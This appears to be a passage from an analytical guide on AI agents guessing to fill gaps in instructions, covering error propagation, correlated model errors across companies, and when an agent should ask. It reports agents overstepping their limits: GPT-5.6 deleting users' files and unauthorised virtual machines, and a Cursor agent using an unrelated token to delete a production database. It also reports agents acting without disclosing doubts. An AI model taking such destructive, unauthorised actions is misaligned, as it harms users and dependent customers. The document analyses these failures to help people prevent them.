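|---|---|---|
| Product | 73.6% | 69.9% |
| Weakest link | 80% | 76% |
| Mean with equal weights | 86% | 81.7% |

The choice of rule changes the estimated failure rate from 18% to 30%. For the payments, the weighted mean is clearly too optimistic, because a correct amount doesn't help if the money goes to the wrong account. The product is right if the two inputs go wrong independently. Azevedo suggests the weakest-link rule for tasks where every input has to be correct, but the 76% success rate it gives here is the best case, which would hold only if the amounts were never wrong in a run with correct bank details. The weighted mean would suit a task like a cash forecast, in which one wrong amount shifts the total only slightly.

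Inputs can also share a source. If the agent that calculates the payments and the agent that updates the ledger both read the "pay in full" note, their outputs will agree and both will be wrong, so a third agent that compares them will find no error. Azevedo calls this a diamond pattern, because the paths split after the shared source and meet again, and reports that quality at the meeting point drops by 29% when the source fails. That figure comes from a theoretical model with simulated data, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of its size in a real accounts department.

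### When one incident makes the next more likely

The manager may have a log of incidents without knowing which carrier connected them. In that case she can use a self-exciting model, known to statisticians as a Hawkes process, which needs only the times and types of past incidents:

current rate of incidents = baseline rate + contributions from past incidents

Each incident temporarily raises the rate of later incidents. Suppose the invoice agent has a baseline of 0.05 incidents a week, or one every 20 weeks. An incident adds 0.3 to the expected number in the following week, 0.15 the week after, and half as much again each week after that. These additions sum to 0.6, so each incident leads to 0.6 others on average. This sum plays the same role as R, and the long-run rate is 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.125 incidents a week, or one every eight weeks.

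Yan and colleagues distinguish two types of incident. A state incident is a false belief about the project, and an action incident is an invalid or impossible action. An incident of either type can raise the rate of both types. In one of their examples, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a login step was missing, even after inspecting the code that contained it.

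The researchers tested whether past incidents help predict later ones by comparing models with and without an incident history on data they had not used for fitting. One dataset contained 52 incidents in 78 coding sessions, and the other came from 950 runs of tasks in which the agent's goals conflicted with its constraints. Including the history improved the predictions on both, but on the second dataset the better model gave the actual outcomes only about 0.4% more probability per decision on average.

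The analysis was exploratory and the incident labels were provisional. It also can't show that one incident caused another, because some sessions are harder than others and the researchers could allow for only some of the differences, such as the repository and the type of task. The manager would face the same difficulty if several overpayments occurred at the end of a quarter. They would justify a higher R only if the agent had copied its earlier mistake, but they might have occurred because more suppliers issued credit notes.

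How much supervision is worthwhile depends partly on how strong this effect is. Yan and colleagues trained a program to decide when a human should take over in a simulated project. Starting from autonomous operation, it gave humans control 0.9% of the time when past incidents had half their normal influence, 46.4% at normal influence, and 73.6% at one and a half times normal. The percentages depend on invented costs, but they suggest that a company that treats incidents as unrelated could supervise too little.

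### When extra agents help

A company that worries about wrong guesses might add more agents to check the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from 2025. They tried 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with the same total computing budget for teams and single agents. The averages were:

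| Structure | Tasks solved | Error amplification in the work logs |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and workers | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, with some discussion among workers | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that the agents produced. It does not mean that separate agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimate that failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates imply a factor of 1.18 for separate agents and roughly 1 for the other teams. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure did not by itself significantly predict team performance.

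In the structure that did worst, which Kim and colleagues call "independent", agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Despite the name, nobody independently checked the work, and factual errors rose by 4.6%. In teams where a coordinator or other agents cross-checked the work, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7%, and by 31.4% on financial analysis, where numerical answers are easier to verify.

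Fewer factual errors did not always mean more finished work. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. On a planning task whose steps had to be done in order, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The invoice job includes both kinds of work, since supplier lookups are easy to divide but the payments depend on the amounts.

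None of this measures how well a team catches a wrong guess about an unstated rule. To catch one, a checker needs information that the guess has not shaped. Suppose a checking agent finds 70% of wrong payment lists when it works from the original invoices and credit notes. Two such agents would together miss 9% if their errors were independent (0.3 × 0.3). But if both first read the "pay in full" note, and it misled both in the same 60% of cases, they would miss at least 60%. Adding more checkers would not bring the rate below 60% if the note misled them in those cases too.

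The manager should therefore give the checking agent the source documents but withhold the first agent's notes and conclusions until the checker has produced its own list. This keeps the checker from copying the first agent's guess, but its instructions still have the same gap, and a checker built on the same model may well fill it the same way. A difference between the two lists is a good reason to ask her about credit notes, but agreement is no stronger evidence here than it was between trial runs.

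## Estimate how many users and organisations get the same wrong guess

A wrong guess can affect people outside one organisation in two ways. Agents at unconnected organisations may make the same guess because they run on the same model, or one organisation's wrong guess may harm the customers and partners that rely on it. These need separate estimates because the spread of shared guesses depends on how many organisations use the model, while knock-on harm depends on how many customers and partners rely on the organisation that made the guess.

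When agents at different companies make the same wrong guess, it matters to anyone responsible for many companies at once, such as the firm that sells the agent, an insurer, or the head office of a group with dozens of subsidiaries. The overlap doesn't change the finance manager's own expected loss.

### The same gap at a thousand companies

Suppose 1,000 companies give their agents much the same one-line instruction, and each agent has an 8% chance of wrongly ignoring credit notes. On average, 80 companies will overpay. The actual number is likely to be further from 80 if the agents tend to make this mistake together.

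Let n be the number of companies, p the chance of a wrong guess at each, and ρ the correlation between any two companies' results. If ρ is 0, a wrong guess at one company doesn't help to predict a wrong guess at another. If ρ is 1, they are always right or wrong together. Then:

average number of companies with a wrong guess = np

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

To derive the variance, count each company as 1 if its agent guesses wrong and 0 if not. Each company contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of companies contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the number typically falls from the average:

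| ρ | Average | Standard deviation | Chance that a second company is wrong if one is | Equivalent number of independent companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8.6 | 8% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 28 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 86 | 17% | 10 |
| 1 | 80 | 271 | 100% | 1 |

The last column is n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With a correlation ρ of only 0.1, an insurer that covers 1,000 companies spreads its risk about as well as one that covers ten independent companies. When ρ is 1, there is an 8% chance that all 1,000 companies are wrong and a 92% chance that none is, so the average of 80 wrong companies never occurs.

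If every wrong guess costs €500, the expected loss is €40,000 whatever the correlation. Correlation matters when many errors at once do more damage than the same number spread over time. Suppose the agent supplier's support team can correct payments for 100 companies a week. If errors are independent, there is about a 1% chance that more than 100 companies need help, but if they are perfectly correlated, there is an 8% chance that 900 companies have to wait.

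### Where the correlation comes from

ρ can be low even when companies use the same model. Suppose the manager runs her trial many times from the same starting state, and the agent ignores credit notes in 8% of the runs. The outcome then varies randomly between runs, so other companies in her position would each have an independent 8% risk. ρ is high when the model fills a particular gap the same way nearly every time. The 8% is then an average over gaps that it nearly always gets right and a few that it nearly always gets wrong.

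Someone with trial results for many gaps can therefore estimate ρ from how much the rates differ:

ρ = variance of the wrong-guess rate across gaps ÷ [p(1 − p)]

Suppose an agent guesses wrong in 2% of runs at nine gaps and in 62% of runs at a tenth. The average is still 8%, but ρ is about 0.44. If 1,000 companies all met the same one of these gaps, chosen at random, about 20 would usually get a wrong guess, but one time in ten about 620 would. Estimating ρ takes many runs per gap, because random variation also makes the measured rates differ. With ten runs per gap, the formula would give a ρ of about 0.1 even if the true rates were identical.

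Reliability engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. A plant may have two pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but if they share a power supply, both stop when it goes down. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate it. The model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable the whole group, and that the rest are independent.

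If each pump had an 8% chance of failing and all failures were independent, both would fail 0.64% of the time. If a tenth of each pump's failures had a common cause (β = 0.1), that cause would stop both pumps 0.8% of the time (0.1 × 8%). Adding the cases where both fail separately brings the total to about 1.3%, about twice the risk with independent failures.

For the invoice agents, a common cause might be the model's default, a standard prompt that comes with the accounting software, or an update that changes the model for every customer on the same day. If β is 0.1, there is a 0.8% chance that all 1,000 companies guess wrong together. Otherwise, about 73 do. The standard deviation is 83, close to the figure for a ρ of 0.1, but it is a poor guide to what an observer would see. If the common cause had an independent 0.8% chance of occurring each week, about two years in three would pass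 without it. A year without such an event is therefore weak evidence that the agents' errors are independent.

The beta-factor model is crude because a common cause may affect only some of the group. It also requires a value for β, which engineers can base on records of past equipment failures, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable record for AI agents.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

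Companies could try to avoid shared wrong guesses by using different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the models really are. They took the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer:

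| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than random choice would predict. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

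Random choice is a low standard, though, because people who get a question wrong also tend to choose the more tempting wrong answers. These figures don't show whether models agree on wrong answers more than people do. On creative tasks, at least, a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which Kim and colleagues cite, found that models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did.

Choosing a model from another company reduced agreement on wrong answers only slightly. Two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face.

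More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. Another possible explanation is that some official answers on the leaderboard are wrong, in which case the best models would agree on the true answer and be marked wrong.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This is closer to ρ than the agreement rates are, but it is probably too high, because if the human rater was unusually harsh about one résumé, every model would seem too generous about it.

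All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and none involved an agent filling a gap in its instructions. The agreement rates measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often both are wrong. An agent either deducts credit notes or doesn't, so any two agents that get this wrong make the same mistake. The agreement rates are more useful to an assessor for gaps with many possible answers, such as which definition of a lost customer to use.

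In the coding tests described earlier, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread one repair in the same way, but some gaps that always stopped GPT-5.2 often didn't stop Sonnet. Using several models probably reduces the correlation between wrong guesses, but leaderboards don't show by how much.

Shared errors also affect companies' measurements of wrong guesses. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the grader's own developer or family. If the manager lets a model grade her trial runs, she should check a sample against the payment list that she or the clerk wrote.

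### The argument against everyone using the best model

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a mathematical model of firms hiring from the same pool of applicants to show that firms can make worse decisions overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even when it is the most accurate choice for each firm on its own. When firms assess applicants separately, one firm may recognise a good applicant whom another has underrated. This is less likely if they all use the same ranking.

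Bommasani and others (2022) considered what happens to job applicants when every employer uses the same system. Anyone the system wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. They also examined whether systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model, tend to produce the same outcomes. If so, employers could buy from different vendors and still reject the same people.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with their résumé ratings. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the models' shared low ratings were correct. The simulation also gave every firm the same job description, which made their choices more alike than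 they would be in practice.

A similar conflict between individual and shared interests can arise with the invoice agents. Suppose model A has an 8% chance of a wrong default on credit notes and model B has a 10% chance. All the companies that use a given model get the same default, and the two models' defaults are independent. Each company would prefer A:

| Choice of model | Average number wrong | Chance that all 1,000 are wrong | Chance that at least 500 are wrong |
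|---|---|---|---|
| All use A | 80 | 8% | 8% |
| Half use A, half use B | 90 | 0.8% | 17.2% |

Splitting the companies between two models makes the worst outcome ten times less likely, but it raises the average number of errors and makes it more likely that half the companies are wrong. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how much worse 1,000 simultaneous errors are than 500. It probably isn't worthwhile for small overpayments that suppliers will refund, but it might be if all the companies used the same bank and 1,000 disputes would overwhelm it.

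Monoculture can also have benefits. Kim and colleagues cite work by Peng and Garg in which monoculture helps job applicants on average, because applicants who receive offers have more employers to choose from.

### Whether differences between companies break the correlation

No two companies give their agents exactly the same procedures, past payments, saved notes and harness, and any of these might change the guess. In AM-Bench, the harness alone made a large difference to how often some models asked questions. These differences are a good reason to doubt that ρ is ever 1 across real companies.

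But even a small correlation matters when there are many companies, because the variance formula multiplies ρ by n − 1. With 1,000 companies, a ρ of 0.001 doubles the variance. An insurer could ignore the correlation only if differences between companies removed almost all of it.

The differences also have to be relevant to the missing instruction. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 companies have written procedures for treating credit notes, and their agents read them. The other 600 differ in industry and invoice volume but have no such procedures. If the model's default is wrong, it can still be wrong at all 600. The procedures reduce the number of companies exposed to the error without reducing the correlation among the rest.

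Companies that buy the same accounting product may also have less varied contexts than they think, because the vendor supplies the harness and most of the standing instructions. Changing the prompt may not make the guesses much more varied either. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which a model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from, and different prompts and sampling settings didn't fix this. The study didn't measure errors, so it only suggests that a model's tendencies can persist when the prompt is reworded.

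### Deleted files in July 2026

In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files without being told to. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes two of the cases. The investor Matt Shumer said that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the model, deleted almost all the files on his Mac while running with fewer safety restrictions than normal. Bruno Lemos, a developer at Unlayer, said that the same model wiped the database that his live service used.

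Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the most common pattern, users had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to their computers without a sandbox to limit which files it could reach. The model then tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, but deleted the personal folder by mistake.

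Shumer's case seems to fit this pattern. According to the AI Incident Database, a sub-agent reportedly misread the HOME setting and ran a command to delete his personal folder. Lemos's case looks different, since the model reportedly told him it had run tests that deleted the data. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, counted three developers with separate incidents and noted that nobody had confirmed a shared flaw behind them. The reports may therefore include both a repeated mistake and unrelated ones.

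Deleting the wrong folder is arguably a slip rather than a wrong guess, because the deletion was apparently aimed at something else. But unlike an ordinary slip, it happened in much the same way to different people, which suggests a common cause. The usual pattern required full access and no sandbox, so most users were presumably never exposed.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, contains a clearer example of a wrong guess. A user authorised the model to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When the model couldn't find them where it looked, it chose 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost.

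OpenAI attributed this kind of misbehaviour partly to the model assuming that an action is allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. This default could affect any user whose instructions leave something out. In simulations based on OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The effect could be stronger when the developer's prompt emphasised persistence, so companies with similar prompts could also get similar errors.

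An assessor can't get a value for p or ρ from any of this. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports the company's view that the deletions were extremely rare. The handful of complaints could come from nearly all the victims or only a small share of them, since others may have blamed themselves or never posted about it. The number of people who ran the model with full access isn't public either.

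### Whether a shared mistake gets fixed sooner

When a mistake affects many users, somebody is likely to notice it early, and one repair can help everyone. Suppose 1,000 companies have the same wrong guess in their weekly payment job, and each has a 2% chance per week of noticing. If each company had to find the mistake itself, it would take 50 weeks on average, and together they would run about 50,000 wrong jobs. But about 20 companies would notice in the first week. If they complained and the supplier corrected the agent for everyone after five weeks, there would be at most 5,000 wrong jobs.

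OpenAI responded fairly quickly to the July deletions. The AI Incident Database dates Shumer's loss to 10 July. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by 16 July OpenAI had released a version of Codex that blocked more forms of the forced-deletion command. Renascence's news summary, *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), reported on 20 August that a later fix made Codex check what a deletion command would delete before running it. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

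However, OpenAI had described the underlying tendency in the system card before the July complaints, and similar complaints go back further. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that files had vanished from several folders on 7 March while Codex was running GPT-5.4 with full access. Another user said they had asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project and lost about 700 GB from the whole drive. Nobody has verified these accounts, and the losses may have had a different cause from those reported in July. If they were related, the first reports came four months before the fix.

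A quick fix also helps less when the first mistake does lasting damage. A supplier can return a €500 overpayment, but a fix released in August couldn't recover files that someone lost in July and hadn't backed up.

With the credit notes, the agent's supplier may also have no bug to fix. Deleting a user's personal folder is wrong for everybody, but some companies want every invoice paid in full and credit notes refunded separately. Deducting credit notes by default would correct the payments at some companies and make them wrong at others. The supplier could make the agent ask each new customer once, but it would first have to notice that complaints from 20 companies, which look like separate misunderstandings, have the same cause.

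### When others depend on the organisation that guessed

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking their vehicles. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, which was hosted by Railway.

Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its login details didn't match, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the production data and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

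The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. These firms hadn't given an agent any instructions, and some may not have known that PocketOS used one.

Crane wrote his post before he knew whether the missing data could be recovered. Railway recovered it, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had spoken to Crane. Much of the harm to the rental firms therefore came from the hours without records rather than from permanent loss.

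Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. The model produced this explanation after the event, in answer to a question that invited one, so it doesn't prove what led to the deletion, though many people read it as a confession. The agent may have assumed that the deletion was limited to staging, or it may never have considered the question and then written a plausible reason. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat the details with caution because some came from the chatbot.

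The deletion itself has better support. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Repeating the task in a copy of the system, while varying how clearly the staging and production volumes are labelled, would give better evidence about the agent's assumption than anything it wrote afterwards.

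The agent's reply also cited a rule against destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so the rule, read literally, gave no guidance on deleting a storage volume, though a person would surely have understood its purpose.

Railway's part in the incident shows how the two kinds of spread can occur together. Its web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Other customers had the same weakness, so the same guess by their agents could have had the same result. Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to that interface for everyone. Abdelwahab adds that narrower tokens were available, but that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious.

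To estimate knock-on harm, the assessor needs to know how many organisations rely on the one using the agent, and what share of them a wrong guess would affect. Suppose an accounting firm uses the invoice agent to pay bills for 40 clients, with one set of instructions for all of them. If the agent has an 8% chance of guessing wrong, the guess would affect 3.2 clients on average, but the actual number would be either 0 or 40. If 25 such firms served 1,000 clients in total, the average would be 80 again. Even if the firms' errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 54, compared with 8.6 if each client's risk were separate. If all 25 firms also used a model with the same default, the standard deviation could rise to 271.

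The finance manager may also be affected by a wrong guess that someone else's agent makes. Even if her own instruction were perfect, her payments would stop if an agent at her accounting-software provider deleted the supplier records. She can't list the gaps in instructions that somebody else wrote, but she can ask the provider whether an agent can change or delete her data, and how long she would have to work without it if that happened.

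## Decide when the agent should ask

A question takes up the manager's time and can delay the payments, so the agent should ask only if the answer is likely to be worth the interruption and any delay. Decision theory has a standard way to make this comparison. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Howard valued a piece of information by how much it improves the expected result of a decision, so information that could not change the decision is worth nothing. Horvitz applied similar reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to software that can act for its user, ask first or do nothing.

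For an instruction gap, let p be the chance that the agent's guess would be wrong, L the loss that an answer would avert if it were, and c the cost of the question. Guessing loses p × L on average, so the agent should ask when:

p × L > c

Suppose 10% of the agent's guesses about credit notes are wrong, as in the trials. (The 8% chance of a wrong guess per run is too low here because it includes runs in which the agent doesn't guess.) When it guesses wrong, the agent overpays by €500, but suppliers refund most overpayments, so say each wrong guess costs the company €200 in the end. Guessing then costs €20 on average, slightly less than asking, which costs €25 in the manager's time and in delay.

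That holds only if the guess affects a single job. If the agent saves "pay in full" as a note and the reproduction number is 0.6, a wrong guess affects 2.5 jobs on average. If the note stays in memory all year, it could affect about 32:

| Payment jobs affected by a wrong guess | Average loss from guessing | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20 | €25 |
| 2.5 | €50 | €25 |
| 32 | €640 | €25 |

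Asking becomes better than guessing once a wrong guess affects more than 1.25 jobs on average, which corresponds to a reproduction number of only 0.2. Someone who judges each job separately would therefore tell the agent to guess in many cases where it ought to ask.

L includes only the loss that an answer would prevent. In PersonaCUABench, agents asked about an omitted requirement in 33 cases and then met it in only 10. If the invoice agent used answers no better, a question would prevent about €15 of the €50 loss and would not be worth its €25 cost.

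The cost of a question is harder to estimate. Pu and colleagues measured how much agents gained from asking but did not put a price on the user's time. The cost also depends on whether the answer is saved. If a manager spends €25 of her time answering a question, answering it every week costs €1,300 a year, while saving the answer costs €25 once. But a saved answer spreads just as a saved guess does, so it should carry a date and the name of the person who gave it.

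### Five ways to handle a gap

The manager has more choices than a question or a silent guess:

- Ask at the start. One message can cover several gaps, and the agent has no work to redo. But some of the questions will be unnecessary. If suppliers have open credit notes in only four weeks out of ten, six of every ten weekly questions about them are wasted.
- Ask when the gap matters, which here means when the agent finds a credit note and before it fills in the amount. In the same example, this reduces the average cost from €25 to €10 a week, and the manager can see the actual invoice. She has to be reachable at that moment, though.
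- State the assumption and proceed. This suits gaps where a wrong guess is cheap to correct, such as whether to include last week's unpaid invoices, but not the amount of a bank transfer.
- Take a reversible step first. The agent can prepare the transfers as drafts, or pay the suppliers that have no credit notes. This gives the manager time to answer, but she still has to do so.
- Write a standing default, such as "deduct open credit notes, and ask if the supplier disputes one". It takes one decision and applies every week. It covers only gaps that somebody already knows about, and a long list of defaults is harder for the model to follow.

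The manager should write a default for the credit notes, because she now knows about the gap and the right treatment rarely changes. The agent should ask each time a bank account differs from the supplier's record, because she can't determine from a general rule whether a particular change is genuine.

An agent that can undo its actions may not state its assumptions. In one test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, 13 older models were asked to act on one record, but a search returned two matches. When the researchers made the action reversible, models that had held back acted more often. But of the 12 models that acted, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

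### How quickly an answer loses its value

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They took 84 tasks with missing details from LHAW and ran each one under seven conditions. The agent had the complete instruction from the start, never got the missing detail, or received it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, measured against the number of actions the same model took with complete instructions. A simulated user volunteered the detail, and the agents couldn't ask questions, which separated the effect of timing from the agent's ability to notice the gap.

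Three models attempted all the tasks and a fourth attempted some of them, for more than 6,000 runs in total. These are the shares of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, for the sets and kinds of gap with a usable signal:

| Task set and missing detail | Never told | Told at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
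| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, telling the agent its goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as telling it at the start, but waiting until 30% lost most of the benefit. On the coding tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, late answers still helped a good deal. The office tasks of TheAgentCompany revealed little about timing, because agents seldom solved them even with complete instructions.

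The detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. On the coding tasks, agents that got the missing detail 90% of the way through did better than agents that never got it, for all four kinds of gap. The clearest case for the claim is missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, where agents scored 25% with a late answer and 33% with none, a difference of about two of the 28 combinations of task and model.

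Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depend on the detail)

The formula treats every dependent action as impossible to undo, so it fits the invoices poorly. By step 19 of the payment job, 12 of the 19 steps rest on the guess from step 8, so under the formula an answer would keep at most 37% of its original value. But no money has moved, and the agent could still correct every amount. When it sends the payments at step 20, most of the answer's value disappears at once. The manager should set the deadline for questions just before the first step that is hard to undo.

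When agents decided for themselves whether and when to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 300 further sessions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking more often didn't guarantee a better result, since Claude finished 11% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 finished 3%.

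### Asking before the work or during it

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit. A second model checked the client's replies. The agent then built the software without further help and passed only if the software met every acceptance test. In a separate run that started from the same conversation, the agent answered questions about what the client wanted.

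GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 39%, the lowest of the nine models. With only 100 tasks, the order of the top models is uncertain. Astra also had the best score for understanding the requirements, at 87.5%.

The prompt told the agents to ask about missing requirements, and nothing limited the number of questions. Even so, they stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model.

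For two of the smaller models, Li and colleagues also varied when the agent could ask:

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions throughout | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Agents that could ask questions throughout the work got much worse results, and understood the requirements less well, than agents that had to finish asking before they began coding. The researchers suggest that new answers became mixed up with old assumptions and half-revised code. They didn't run this comparison on Astra or the Claude models, which may cope better.

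The agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the client's files before and between questions, so what worked was looking first, then asking, then building. The tasks in *HiL Bench* have missing or contradictory details that emerge as the agent explores, and an agent that asked all its questions on reading the request would miss them. The invoice agent reads the invoices and supplier records in its first seven steps, which change nothing, so the best time to ask is between steps 7 and 8.

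### Whether agents can judge when to ask

An agent busy with a task may not be the best judge of whether it needs help. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the work between two agents, one that edited the code and one that watched for missing information. They tested this on repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified with details removed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

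*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an online summary of the study, reports that Claude solved 54.8% of tasks without asking questions and 70.4% with complete descriptions, so the pair recovered nearly all of the loss. The pair asked about three questions on each of 69% of the tasks. On the rest, it solved 77%, about the same as the version that couldn't ask solved on those tasks, which suggests that it was good at leaving harmless gaps alone.

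A pair built on Kimi K2.6 reached the same 69.4% but asked questions on 87% of the tasks, almost nine each time. That is about 760 questions per 100 tasks, against 210 for Claude. At €25 a question, the extra questions would cost €13,750. The two pairs would still be rated equally good if the score left out the user's time.

Other researchers think the model shouldn't make this decision alone. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that systems like Edwards and Schuster's often fail to ask necessary questions. It presents a rival method that finds questions and filters out the unnecessary ones. With at most five questions per task, this method balanced missed questions against unnecessary ones better, for agents built on four different models.

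*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a fixed threshold instead. Before each action, the agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, and must ask if the rating reaches the threshold. This resembles the rule p > c ÷ L, but the threshold stays the same whatever the stakes. Under the rule, at €25 a question, the invoice agent should ask above a 12.5% chance of error when €200 is at risk, and above 0.6% when €4,000 is. A model's rating of its own uncertainty is also not a measured wrong rate.

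The manager also can't rely on the agent to consider the stakes, because the agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted only slightly less readily when a mistake would do wide and lasting damage. She should do the calculation for each gap and put the result in the instructions, for example "ask me before paying into an account that differs from the supplier's record".

### Two objections to weighing the odds

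*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* takes a stricter view, which its authors contrast with Howard's and Horvitz's. An action depends on certain claims being true, such as that only one flight reservation matches the name the user gave. However unlikely a mix-up is, the agent must see that each claim holds or have the user settle it before acting. If it can do neither, it must disclose the doubt while the action can still be undone.

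One reason to prefer this standard is that nobody may know p. Another is that the loss may fall on someone else, such as a second customer with the same name whose flight the agent cancels. L should include that person's loss, but the user has little reason to consider it.

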